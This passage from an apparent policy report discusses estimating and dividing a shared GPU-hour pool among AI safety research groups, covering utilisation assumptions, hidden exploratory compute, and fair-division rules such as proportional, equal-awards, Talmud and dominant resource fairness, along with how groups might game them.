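Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38% to 43% on up to 16,000 H100s. The example run would take 112 GPU-hours at 30% and 67 at 50%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 15%, the example run would take 225 GPU-hours.

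The formula does fairly well on a real safety project. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats to make it harder for others to teach the models this material later. At 40% utilisation the formula gives about 16,000 GPU-hours per model, and the paper reports 15,632. But the paper also reports 56% utilisation, which would give only about 11,300. That utilisation figure may include operations that the formula leaves out. Reviewers can use an estimate like this to catch a request for ten times too much computing, but it isn't precise enough to dispute a difference of 20%.

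For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate of training computation counts only the parameters active for each token. If 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters are active, training takes about as much computation per token as it would for an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, although the GPUs still need memory for all 100 billion.

The compute needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses GPUs inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in the example would take 169 GPU-hours at 20% utilisation and 3,370 at 1%. A reviewer would therefore learn more from a short trial than from the formula.

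### Running models instead of training them

Interpretability researchers mostly run finished models, which takes two operations per parameter for each token instead of the six needed for training. Recording the activity of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one GPU-hour at the speed in the example. But if a researcher keeps the model loaded on four GPUs for eight hours a day over 60 working days, the group uses 1,920 GPU-hours. So the estimate should be the number of GPUs multiplied by the time the group holds them. The reviewer should also ask whether the group could make all its recordings at once and then release the GPUs.

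Other interpretability projects need a lot of compute. Researchers may train a second model to break recordings of a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, and doing this exhaustively for a large model could take more compute than training that model did.

For an evaluation, the estimate starts with the number of tasks and repetitions and how much text the model reads and writes in each attempt. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents help with everyday tasks, needed about 1,000 attempts per model. Its researchers estimate that each model read 100 million tokens and wrote 50 million, and that testing seven models through APIs cost \$1,500. At the prices listed in the paper, those tokens would cost about \$2,430. Discounts on repeated input can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5's output alone would cost \$750 at the listed price, and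 the paper gives \$500 as that model's total. Some models may have written less than the average. A reviewer can do this check in ten minutes, and an applicant should be able to explain such a gap.

Doubling the length of an evaluation can more than double the compute it needs. This often happened in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, when agents could send 30 messages instead of 15. One reason is that an agent rereads the conversation before each new message. If every message adds the same amount of text, an agent reads 120 message-lengths over 15 messages (1 + 2 + … + 15) and 465 over 30, almost four times as much.

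There is also no single correct amount of compute for an evaluation. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest compute limits understate what AI agents can do on cyber tasks. If a group wants to know the worst a model could do, the compute it needs depends on how much a determined attacker could spend. The committee has to judge how much that is, because no formula can determine it.

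### Runs that never reach the paper

Published compute figures often leave out most of the computing a project used. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new language-model design, reports 3,700 GPU-hours for the experiments it describes and another 7,000 for exploratory ones it left out. *IADR* (2026), on simulating a physical process with a neural network, lists runs totalling 284 GPU-hours, while the whole project took more than 2,900.

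*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an AI project uses compute, based on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the AI lab Kyutai. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. Designing and tuning them took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Safety analyses and ablations, in which researchers change or remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, took 11%.

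| Project or company | Total compute as a multiple of final or reported runs |
|---|---|
| *DeepLoop* | 2.9 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 |
| Moshi's language model, a fairly standard design | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 |
| *IADR* | More than 10 |
| OpenAI in 2024 | 10.4 |
| Moshi's main model, a novel design | About 40 |

The company figures follow from Denain and Wu's estimates, which compare spending on all research and development with spending on final runs, and so include basic research and models the companies never released. The company figures aren't directly comparable with those for single projects, but in every case the final or reported runs made up less than half of the total.

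Machines also break down during a run. The main training run of Apertus, an open language model trained at a Swiss public computing centre, used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures or downtime, according to *Apertus* (2025). The paper estimates that with overheads, training would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, almost 50% more.

A reviewer who counts only the final runs will therefore cut honest requests. The 84-hour run above becomes 421 hours if the group trains the model five times to check that a result isn't luck, and about 1,260 if tuning and failed runs triple that total. These cuts matter most for new groups, because an established group can do its tuning and failed runs on its own machines and apply to the pool only for the final runs.

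An application form could have separate lines for final runs, repetitions, tuning and failures. Given the figures above, a multiplier of two or three seems reasonable for repeating a known method and perhaps ten for a new one. A group that asks for forty may need that much, but the operator should release its hours in stages, as the UK's pool does.

### Checking the request

A pilot run is the best check on a training request. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (*\$100K or 100 Days*, 2024) timed a few training steps on the GPUs in question and multiplied by the number of steps in the full run. Testing nearly 3,000 setups took about 2,000 GPU-hours, an average of less than one GPU-hour each. Estimates from chip specifications alone, which assumed 100% utilisation, were too optimistic by a factor of six for ordinary settings.

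A group can still exaggerate its need by timing its pilot with slow settings, though, and a group with no engineer may do so by accident. In the same study, the best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the ordinary ones, so a figure presented as a measurement could be about four times too high. Computing staff should rerun the pilot with better settings before accepting it. Newcomers may have no GPUs to run a pilot on, so the pool should give any eligible applicant a few dozen hours for one.

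Comparing a request with published benchmarks takes less effort, but an applicant can pick a flattering comparison. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about \$40,000 on 21,730 attempts at agent tasks, or \$1.84 each. *Risky-Bench* spent about 21 cents per attempt by its own estimate. Neither figure is a standard price, because the models and tasks differed. Another comparison found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks, depending on how researchers set up the agents. Benchmarks also put newcomers at a disadvantage if reviewers expect every group to match Meta's utilisation. Reviewers should use published figures to decide which requests to question, but should not cut a request on that basis alone.

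Past use shows whether a group can turn hours into results. Canada's reviewers consider progress made with the previous year's compute, and expect an explanation if a group used little of its award. But relying on past use can tempt groups to run pointless jobs, and it disadvantages newcomers, who have no record. Some holders of Canadian awards can also renew with a short progress report, while everyone else writes an application of up to ten pages. Allen and Taufer describe a similar cycle in research funding, in which institutions with more support staff and infrastructure win more awards, which strengthen them for the next competition.

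The Canadian guide strongly encourages first-time applicants to meet technical staff before the deadline, and the staff will help them calculate what they need. But it expects all applicants to answer technical reviewers' questions within 48 hours, which could be hard for a lone researcher with a full teaching load. A safety pool could offer the same meetings and allow a week for replies.

Of these checks, only asking what other compute a group has favours newcomers. Access can be very uneven. In the 2023 survey of language-processing researchers, 87.8% of those who gave a figure had access to 9.7% of the GPUs. The obvious way to cheat is to leave out a collaborator's cluster or unspent cloud credits. The committee could require a signed list and cancel the award if the list turns out to be false.

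The committee should also ask what a group can do with its other GPUs. In a survey of 50 academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% couldn't run one job across several machines on their institution's cluster. A group like that may have plenty of hours for small experiments but be unable to run a large one. If the committee subtracts every hour a group has raised for itself from the group's need, the group gains nothing by raising more. It seems fairer to subtract only hours the group can already use for the proposed project, and to ignore those it might buy later.

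Group size is a weak sign of need, because a student working alone needs as many GPUs to load a 70-billion-parameter model as a team of ten. Allocating per head also rewards groups for adding names or splitting in two. Canada lets a lead researcher submit only one application at a time for this kind of award, and rejects joint applications from department colleagues who aren't working on the same project. At the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), collaborators share the lead researcher's place in the queue, so adding people doesn't bring a group more computing. Size is mainly useful for checking whether a group has enough people to run the jobs.

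### Should need decide who gets the hours?

Even a perfect measure of need doesn't show that a group should get what it needs. The committee could instead reward merit, meaning the quality of the group and its proposal, or give each hour of computing to the group that would do the most good with it.

The case for allocating compute by need resembles the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument about medicine in *The Idea of Equality* (1962). He thought the proper ground for distributing medical care was ill health, so a system that treats only sick people who can pay is irrational as well as unkind. Likewise, a pool that exists because some groups lack compute would defeat its own purpose if it gave hours to groups that have plenty. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the purpose of a service doesn't settle who should get it, since nobody thinks a gardener must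 go to the lawns that need him most. But a gardener owns his own labour, so the objection is weaker when applied to a committee spending public money for a stated purpose.

The comparison with medicine has a more serious weakness. A patient's recovery matters for the patient's own sake, but a safety pool exists mainly to protect people AI systems could harm. So a group without GPUs has a much weaker complaint than a patient without treatment, especially if another group would do the same experiment better.

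Aristotle's classic argument for merit, in the *Politics*, is that the best flutes should go to the best flute players, not to the best-born. A skilled group is likely to waste less computing time, and rewarding good proposals gives everyone a reason to write them. Canada's competition relies heavily on a form of merit. The methods count for 70% of the score and the team's ability to manage the computing counts for 30%, and a project that scores 2.0 or less out of 5 gets nothing. Reviewers judge what the researchers will do and whether the request is appropriate, but under the guide they do not score the importance of the research.

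Merit partly reflects past access. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, when he described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. A group that has never had 64 GPUs can't show that it uses them well, just as Aristotle's flute players couldn't have been compared if some of them had never had flutes.

Utilitarians, who judge a distribution by its total benefit, would compare how much good each group could do with its next hour of computing. If each extra hour does less good than the one before, the total is greatest when each group's last hour does the same amount of good. This suits a safety pool well because it counts benefits to the public rather than to the research groups. But it can be harsh. Amartya Sen pointed out in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) that this rule gives a disabled person less income than someone else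 if the disabled person gets half as much enjoyment from any given income. A group with no engineer would likewise get fewer hours because it gets less out of each one.

The three grounds can favor three different groups. Suppose 30,000 hours are left, and the committee can somehow score benefits in points. A college team has no GPUs, and its experiment is worth nothing unless it gets all 30,000 hours. A famous lab has the best proposal, worth 60 points, but without the pool it would finish the work on its own machines nine months later, so the pool's hours would add only the value of finishing sooner. An evaluation team has most of what it needs but is 10,000 hours short.

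| Group | Hours it lacks | Review score | Points the hours would add | Points per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College team | 30,000 | 3.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Famous lab | 0 | 4.8 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Evaluation team | 10,000 | 4.0 | 20 | 2.0 |

The college team has the greatest need, the famous lab has the most merit, and the evaluation team would get the most from each hour. But serving groups in order of benefit per hour doesn't produce the greatest total. The evaluation team would take 10,000 hours and add 20 points. The remaining 20,000 hours would be too few for the college team, so they would go to the lab. That is two-thirds of what the lab wanted, and it would add 10 points. The total would be 30 points, compared with 36 if the college team got everything. When experiments have a minimum useful scale, the committee has to compare whole combinations of awards.

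Nobody can score benefits this precisely. Reviewers already have trouble ranking good proposals, and here they would also have to predict how a project's value changes with the computing hours it gets. A workable compromise is to let need determine the size of a group's claim and to set a merit threshold that a competent newcomer can pass. The committee would then compare expected benefit only for awards large enough to crowd out several other projects.

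Canada leaves importance out of its scoring, which makes sense for a system that serves both astronomers and historians. A safety pool has a narrower purpose, so its committee should be willing to say that some competent, needy projects matter less than others. For large awards, it could first ask each applicant what would happen to the project without the pool. In the example, the famous lab would have to answer that its results would arrive nine months late. Unless that delay was dangerous, the committee could give the hours to another applicant.

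## How do formulas turn needs into shares?

Suppose an advisory body has admitted five groups to a pool of 800,000 GPU-hours and determined how many hours each needs: 100,000 for group A, 200,000 for B, 300,000 for C, 600,000 for D and 800,000 for E. These claims total 2,000,000 hours, so 1,200,000 hours of recognised need will go unmet however the advisory body divides the pool.

Economists call this a claims problem. It has the same form as a bankruptcy, in which someone owes more than they have, and some of the rules for solving it come from old legal texts about creditors. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) put such cases into mathematical form, and a large literature followed, in which a rule is a formula that gives one list of awards for any pool and any claims. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014)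 requires only that no award is negative, no group gets more than its claim, and the awards use up the whole pool. Rules that meet these conditions can still give very different results.

### Four rules for one pool

The table shows what four well-known rules give the five groups, in thousands of GPU-hours.

| Group | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
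| A | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 200 | 80 | 175 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 300 | 120 | 175 | 0 | 150 |
| D | 600 | 240 | 175 | 300 | 250 |
| E | 800 | 320 | 175 | 500 | 250 |

The proportional rule gives every group the same fraction of its claim:

award = λ × claim

Here and in later formulas, λ is the number that makes the awards add up to the pool. In this case it is 800,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.4. Modern bankruptcy law often uses this rule. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) gives the usual reason, that every dollar of debt should count the same. The paper adds that this reasoning considers dollars rather than people, and that other divisions can be just as reasonable.

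The equal awards rule, or constrained equal awards in full, gives every group the same number of hours unless its claim is smaller:

award = min(claim, λ)

One way to calculate it is to hand out the hours evenly, a little at a time. When every group has 100,000, A has all it asked for and drops out. The remaining 300,000 hours give the other four groups 75,000 more each, so λ is 175,000. Computer scientists call the same rule max-min fairness, and many programs that schedule jobs on shared machines use it.

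The equal losses rule cuts every claim by the same amount, but never below zero:

award = max(claim − λ, 0)

Splitting the shortfall of 1,200,000 hours equally among the five groups would cut 240,000 from each claim, which is more than A or B asked for. A and B therefore get nothing, and the other three groups have to absorb the remaining 900,000 hours of the shortfall. That is 300,000 each, which leaves C with nothing as well.

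A gets its full claim if the hours are shared equally and nothing if the cuts are shared equally, although the two policies may sound the same. Lawyers noticed this difference long ago. Aumann and Maschler report that Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, divided a bankrupt estate by equal awards. When all the bidders at an auction backed out, he divided the seller's loss equally among them, with nobody paying more than their bid.

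The Talmud rule comes from a passage of the Babylonian Talmud about three creditors who are owed 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. If the estate is worth 100, they split it equally. If it is worth 300, they split it proportionally and get 50, 100 and 150. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which seems to follow neither principle. Commentators argued about the passage for centuries, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors.

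Aumann and Maschler explained all three cases with another Talmudic ruling, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person has conceded half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, so the first gets three-quarters of the garment and the second gets one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any number of creditors, exactly one division treats every pair this way.

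To find that division, the committee first halves every claim. If the pool is smaller than the sum of the halves, the committee applies the equal awards rule to the halved claims. If the pool is larger, every group gets half its claim, and the committee divides the rest by applying the equal losses rule to the other halves. In the example, the halved claims are 50,000, 100,000, 150,000, 300,000 and 400,000, which add up to 1,000,000. The pool is smaller, so A, B and C get half their claims, and D and E split the remaining 500,000 equally.

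The garment principle gives the same result for any pair. For example, A and E have 300,000 hours between them. A claims only 100,000 of those, so it concedes 200,000 to E. They split the other 100,000 equally, so A gets 50,000 and E gets 250,000.

Half of a claim for GPU-hours has no special importance, although half of a debt may matter to a creditor. Aumann and Maschler suggest that a creditor who gets less than half writes off the debt and is glad of any payment, while one who gets more than half thinks about what is missing. The idea of conceding what you don't claim is more useful, because it gives two groups that want the same block of machines a simple way to divide it.

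O'Neill also proposed a rule based on a queue. The groups arrive in random order, and each takes its full claim until the hours run out. Each group's award is the average of what it would get across all possible orders. For the five groups, the averages are about 38,000, 80,000, 113,000, 255,000 and 313,000 hours, which is close to the proportional division. A funder could therefore draw the order at random, fill claims in that order, and give each group roughly its proportional share on average. In any one year, though, some groups would get their full claim and others nothing.

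### What is an hour worth to each group?

One way to choose between these rules is to consider how the value of an extra hour falls as a group gets more hours. Each of the three simpler rules gives the greatest total benefit under a different assumption about that value.

Equal awards are the best division if an hour's value depends only on how many hours a group already has, so that the 50,000th hour is worth the same in every group, until a group reaches its claim and has no use for more. Proportional division is best if the value depends instead on the fraction of the claim already filled, so that each hour that moves a group from 39% to 40% is worth the same to A as to E. Equal losses are best if an hour's value is proportional to how many hours the group still lacks.

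The last assumption is hard to believe. It means E's first hour is worth eight times as much as A's, simply because E has a larger claim. The equal-losses rule also gives nothing to three of the five groups, which would be strange in a pool meant for groups that lack computing.

The choice between the other two assumptions depends on the research. If groups run their most useful experiments first, the first assumption is about right, and the equal awards rule makes sense. If each claim is for one large study, and a cut means fewer repetitions or a smaller sample, the fraction of the claim that is filled probably matters more. A pool for safety research would contain both kinds of work.

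People's sense of fairness also depends on the situation. Thomson describes a study in which Bosmans and Schokkaert asked people to divide what was left of a bankrupt firm among its investors, or to cut pensions that a scheme could no longer afford. Respondents leaned towards proportional division for the firm and more equal amounts for the pensions. In several other experiments Thomson covers, the proportional rule was the most popular. None of this research was about computing, but it suggests that a committee using equal awards would need to justify its choice more fully, particularly to D and E.

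### What happens if a group exaggerates?

Groups have gamed the rules for shared computing before. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents a rule for dividing computing clusters that was designed partly with this in mind. The slides for the talk give two examples. One company had separate quotas for two types of job, and users who found one quota too small disguised their work as the other type. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, say 80% of the time, so some users kept them busy with loops that did nothing.

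The table shows how E's award, in thousands of GPU-hours, changes if E doubles its claim or pretends to be two groups that need 400,000 hours each.

| Rule | Honest claim | Claim doubled | Split into two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 320 | 457 | 320 |
| Equal awards | 175 | 175 | 280 |
| Equal losses | 500 | 800 | 350 |
| Talmud | 250 | 250 | 333 |

Under the proportional rule, E gains 137,000 hours by doubling its claim, and the other groups lose them. If every group doubled its claim, the awards would stay the same, but if A alone stayed honest, it would get about 21,000 hours instead of 40,000. Under equal losses, E would take the entire pool by doubling its claim.

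Technical review should catch a doubled claim, but it might miss one that is 20% too high. If E claimed 960,000 hours, it would get about 356,000, or 36,000 more than it should. At \$2.74 an hour, the extra hours are worth about \$97,000.

The committee could also cap each claim at the size of the pool. E, which already claims 800,000 hours, could then no longer gain by claiming more, but D could still raise its award from 240,000 to 291,000 hours by raising its claim from 600,000 to 800,000. If all five groups claimed 800,000 hours, the proportional rule would give each 160,000, the same as an equal split, and the committee would learn nothing from the claims.

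The Talmud rule stops E from gaining by inflating its claim only because half of E's true claim already exceeds its award. But B could double its claim from 200,000 to 400,000 hours and raise its award from 100,000 hours to the full 200,000 it needs.

Equal awards holds up much better. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied groups that each have an ideal amount and like an award less the further it is from that amount, in either direction. He wanted a rule with three properties:

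- It is efficient, which in a shortage means that nobody gets more than their ideal amount.
- It is anonymous, so exchanging two groups' names only exchanges their awards.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that no group can do better by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others report.

Sprumont proved that only one rule, which he called the uniform rule, has all three properties. In a shortage, it is the same as equal awards with each group's ideal amount as its claim. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) extended the result to a wider range of preferences of this kind.

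The proof begins with a single group. If the group can't gain by lying, and its award never jumps when its preferences change slightly, then the award must be the middle of three numbers: its ideal amount, a lower limit and an upper limit. The limits depend only on what the other groups report. Anonymity means the same formulas set the limits for every group, and because the awards must add up to the pool, only one pair of formulas is possible.

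The example shows why lying doesn't help. A already gets exactly what it wants. E wants more than 175,000 hours, but it would still get 175,000 if it claimed 1,600,000, and only 150,000 if it claimed 150,000.

The theorem assumes that having too much is harmful, but spare GPU-hours are usually just useless. Suppose A carelessly claims 200,000 hours. All five groups then get 160,000, A wastes 60,000 of them, and each of the others loses 15,000. A neither gains nor loses, so it has little reason to be careful. Singapore's charge for unused forecast hours would give A a reason to claim only what it needs.

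### Splitting and merging

Equal awards has the opposite weakness, because a group can gain by splitting. E gets 280,000 hours instead of 175,000 if it splits in two, and 533,000 if it splits into eight groups that each claim 100,000. If all five groups split into units that each claim 100,000 hours, there would be 20 units with 40,000 hours each. A would then get 40,000 hours and E 320,000, the same as under the proportional rule.

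Under the proportional rule itself, splitting does nothing, because two claims of 400,000 bring in as much as one claim of 800,000.

Groups can also change their total share by merging their claims. If D and E run one large experiment together and submit a single claim of 1,400,000 hours, they get 250,000 hours between them under equal awards, compared with 350,000 if they apply separately. This discourages collaboration. Equal losses has the reverse problem, since it encourages groups to merge just to get more hours. A, B and C get nothing separately, but they would get 200,000 hours if they merged into one group with a claim of 600,000.

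To prevent cheating under proportional awards, computing staff therefore have to check the size of every claim. Under equal awards, the operator has to check who belongs to which group, which seems easier than judging how many repetitions an experiment needs. The operator can allow each lead researcher one application, as Canada does, and can look for shared staff, code and funding. It could also count a joint project as two groups if each group was eligible on its own before the call opened.

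### Weights, floors and caps

Equal awards ignores everything about a group except its claim. A committee that thinks some projects matter more can add weights:

award = min(claim, λ × weight)

Suppose B and D have a weight of 2, because reviewers consider their projects especially important, and the others have a weight of 1. A and B get their full claims of 100,000 and 200,000. C and E get 125,000 each, and D gets 250,000. No group can gain by exaggerating its claim as long as the weights come from somewhere else, such as review scores. (Canada's scaling function also links awards to scores.)

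The proportional rule is a special case of this formula, with each group's claim as its weight. One compromise is to use the square root of the claim as the weight, which gives awards of about 85,000, 120,000, 147,000, 208,000 and 240,000 hours, between the equal and proportional divisions. But the claim still affects the weight, so a group can gain by exaggerating. If E doubled its claim, its award would rise by about 26%, compared with 43% under the proportional rule. E would gain the same 26% by splitting in two, so this compromise has both weaknesses in a milder form.

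Weights can also count the same shortage twice. If claims already exclude computing that groups can get elsewhere, giving extra weight to groups without their own machines favors them again for the same reason. A funder may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

A floor is a minimum award, and a cap is a maximum. One natural floor is an equal share of the pool, or the full claim if that is smaller. Thomson calls this the conditional equal division lower bound. In the example, an equal share is 160,000 hours, so A would get at least 100,000 and the other four at least 160,000 each. That uses 740,000 of the 800,000 hours and leaves the formula only 60,000 to divide, so choosing this floor more or less means choosing equal awards.

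With a lower floor, the exact wording matters. Suppose the committee wants proportional awards with a floor of 100,000 hours and a cap of 250,000. It could calculate proportional awards and raise or lower any that fall outside the limits:

award = min(claim, cap, max(floor, λ × claim))

It could also give every group 100,000 hours to begin with, and then divide the remaining 300,000 in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. Both methods fit the description "proportional, with a floor of 100,000 and a cap of 250,000", but the results are different (in thousands of GPU-hours):

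| Group | Raise or lower awards to the limits | Floor first, then the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 120 |
| C | 117 | 140 |
| D | 233 | 200 |
| E | 250 | 240 |

The committee should publish the formula and a worked example with the call. Otherwise, D and B could each argue that the rules require the method that favours them.

Floors and caps also encourage groups to split. Each new group gets its own floor, and eight floors of 100,000 hours would use up the whole pool.

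### If the pool shrinks after the awards

After the committee announces the awards, a late donation or a broken machine may shrink the pool, say from 800,000 to 600,000 hours. The committee could then apply its rule to the smaller pool using either the original claims or the announced awards as the claims. If both methods always give the same answer, the rule satisfies what Thomson calls "composition down".

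The proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules pass this test because each gives the same result whether the committee starts from the original claims or the announced awards. Under the proportional rule, every award falls by a quarter. Under equal awards, A keeps its 100,000 hours and the others fall to 125,000 each. Under equal losses, D gets 200,000 hours and E gets 400,000. The Talmud rule fails because A keeps its 50,000 hours if the committee starts from the original claims but gets only 25,000 if it starts from the announced awards. If a pool might lose hours during the year, the committee should avoid a rule that gives members a reason to argue over the starting point.

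### When a small award is worthless

Suppose D wants to train one large model and can't do anything useful with fewer than 500,000 hours. The proportional rule gives it 240,000, equal awards 175,000, equal losses 300,000 and the Talmud rule 250,000. All four awards are useless to D, and the hours could have gone to another group. Sprumont's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a group is always better off when its award gets closer to its ideal amount, and D is no better off with 400,000 hours than with none.

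The committee has to decide whether to fund D before it applies any formula. If it gives D 500,000 hours, the other four groups have 300,000 left, or 75,000 each. If it gives D nothing, the equal awards rule gives the others 100,000, 200,000, 250,000 and 250,000. The committee can't use a rule about fairness between claims to choose between these options, because the choice depends on whether D's model is worth more than what the others would do with another 500,000 hours.

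If every group has a minimum, the committee faces a packing problem, because it has to choose a set of groups whose minimums fit in the pool. Suppose the minimums are 60,000 hours for A, 150,000 for B, 100,000 for C, 500,000 for D and 300,000 for E. They add up to 1,110,000, so at least one group has to get nothing. The pool has room for A, B, C and E, or for D and E, or for D with any two of A, B and C. The minimums for A, B, C and D add up to 810,000, which is just over the limit.

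Choosing the combination with the greatest total benefit is a standard problem in computer science, called the knapsack problem. With 50 groups there are about a thousand trillion combinations, but ordinary software can usually find the best one quickly. However, reviewers would have to put a number on each project's benefit, which is difficult because they already struggle to rank good proposals. A small error in a minimum can matter just as much. For example, if D could manage with 490,000 hours, it would fit alongside A, B and C.

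The committee could avoid scoring benefits by funding as many groups as possible, which in the example means A, B, C and E. After meeting their minimums, it has 190,000 hours left. If it shares these equally, giving no group more than its claim, A and B get their full claims, C gets 150,000 and E gets 350,000. But D would lose every year to groups with smaller experiments, which may be the groups that could most easily have found computing elsewhere.

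E also has a reason to overstate its minimum. If it says it needs at least 490,000 hours instead of 300,000, the four groups' minimums still just fit in the pool, and E gets the entire surplus. But if it says 500,000, they no longer fit, and E could end up with nothing. E won't know the other groups' minimums, so overstating its own is risky. A committee should keep the minimums secret until it has decided, and have computing staff check them.

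Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, studied shared computers whose users run tasks that need a fixed bundle of resources, so that half a bundle is worth nothing. They proved that no rule for dividing these resources can do three things at once: waste nothing, leave every user at least as well off as an equal split would, and give nobody a reason to lie.

Parkes and colleagues also had to relax the usual requirement that nobody should prefer someone else's award to their own. If two groups each need the whole of one machine, the only way to avoid envy is to leave the machine idle. The researchers therefore allow some envy, as long as it would disappear if the other user had one bundle less. Their rule meets this weaker condition, wastes nothing and leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. However, users can sometimes gain by lying.

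The groups could also draw lots. If the five groups queue in random order and each takes up to its full claim, D gets at least 500,000 hours in 46 of the 120 possible orders (38%). The four rules in the first table never give it enough. Some national centres, including one in the Czech Republic, instead grant requests in full or not at all.

A simple solution would be to handle the two kinds of claim separately. Each year, the committee would decide on merit whether to fund one or two experiments that need a very large minimum number of hours. It would divide the remaining hours by equal awards among groups that can use whatever they get. The committee would have to set the size of both parts before reading the applications, or a persuasive large project could gradually take hours from everyone else.

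### Dividing more than one resource

Besides GPU-hours, the pool might include memory, storage, programmers' time or credits for using companies' models, and groups will want these in different amounts. Dividing each resource equally wastes a lot, because each group gets too much of some resources and too little of others.

Ghodsi and colleagues call their solution dominant resource fairness. Their standard example is a system with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory, shared by two users. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB of memory, and each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

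The first step is to find each user's dominant resource, which is the resource that each of the user's tasks takes the largest fraction of. Each of the first user's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 4/18, or 2/9, of the memory, so that user's dominant resource is memory. Each of the second user's tasks takes 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so that user's dominant resource is processors.

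The rule then gives both users as many tasks as possible while keeping their shares of their dominant resources equal. If the first user runs y tasks and the second runs z, then:

- 2y/9 = z/3, so that the dominant shares are equal;
- y + 3z ≤ 9, because there are 9 processors;
- 4y + z ≤ 18, because there are 18 GB of memory.

The solution is y = 3 and z = 2. The first user gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and the second gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. All the processors are in use, so neither user can use the remaining 4 GB of memory.

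Both users complete more tasks under dominant resource fairness than they would have if each had taken half of everything. With 4.5 processors and 9 GB each, the first would have run out of memory after 2.25 tasks, and the second would have run out of processors after 1.5.

Parkes and colleagues list four properties that the rule has when tasks are divisible and need resources in fixed proportions. Every user does at least as well as with an equal split. Nobody prefers another user's bundle to their own. No user can be made better off without making another worse off. Nobody gains by misstating what their tasks need. For example, if the first user claimed to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, it could run only 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

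A market doesn't give the last of these guarantees. Suppose each user starts with half of everything, and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand. The second user then runs about 1.64 tasks, but if it claims that each task needs 2 GB instead of 1, prices change and it can run 1.8. Ghodsi and colleagues use this example to argue against dividing a cluster by trading, although they accept that trading makes better use of the machines.

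The same method could work for a safety pool that offers both GPU-hours and model access. Suppose a pool has 800,000 GPU-hours and \$400,000 of API credits to divide between two groups. An interpretability group needs 10,000 GPU-hours and \$1,000 of credits for each experiment, while an evaluation group needs 2,000 GPU-hours and \$8,000 of credits.

| | Interpretability group | Evaluation group |
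|---|---|---|
| Experiments with half of everything | 40 | 25 |
| Experiments under dominant resource fairness | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| GPU-hours under dominant resource fairness | 667,000 | 83,000 |
| API credits under dominant resource fairness | \$67,000 | \$333,000 |

Both groups can run two-thirds more experiments than with an equal split. The gain comes from their different needs, so two interpretability groups would gain nothing. Canada uses a similar idea when it charges each job for whichever resource it ties up most, but the charge determines how fast a group uses up its award, not how large the award is.

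However, dominant resource fairness can make users' combined benefit much lower than the maximum possible. It can be as little as about half the maximum with two resources, and even less with more. Parkes and colleagues showed that the same problem affects any rule that protects users from doing worse than an equal split, rules out envy, or rules out lying.

A larger pool can leave a user worse off. Suppose a donor adds 27 processors to the example, for a total of 36, while the memory stays at 18 GB. Each of the second user's tasks now takes a smaller fraction of the processors, so that user must run more tasks to keep the dominant shares equal, and the extra tasks use memory that the first user needs. The first user now runs 2.7 tasks, down from 3, and the second runs 7.2. A consortium member that donated processors might therefore find its own group running fewer experiments. Ghodsi and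 colleagues note that no rule can avoid this if it also wastes nothing and guarantees everyone their equal share.

Dominant resource fairness assumes that each group needs resources in fixed proportions, which is only roughly true of research. An interpretability group that is short of memory can compress its model, and an evaluation group can test an open-weight model on GPUs instead of paying for an API. Minimum sizes are a problem here too, since 0.7 of an experiment may be worth nothing. The rule is also unnecessary if the funder can exchange one resource for another. If GPU-hours and API credits come out of one cash budget, the committee can price each group's claim in dollars and use one of the simpler rules. Dominant resource fairness is useful when the resources can't be exchanged, for example because the hours are on a public machine and the credits are a gift from a company.

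## What do national computing centres do when requests exceed capacity?

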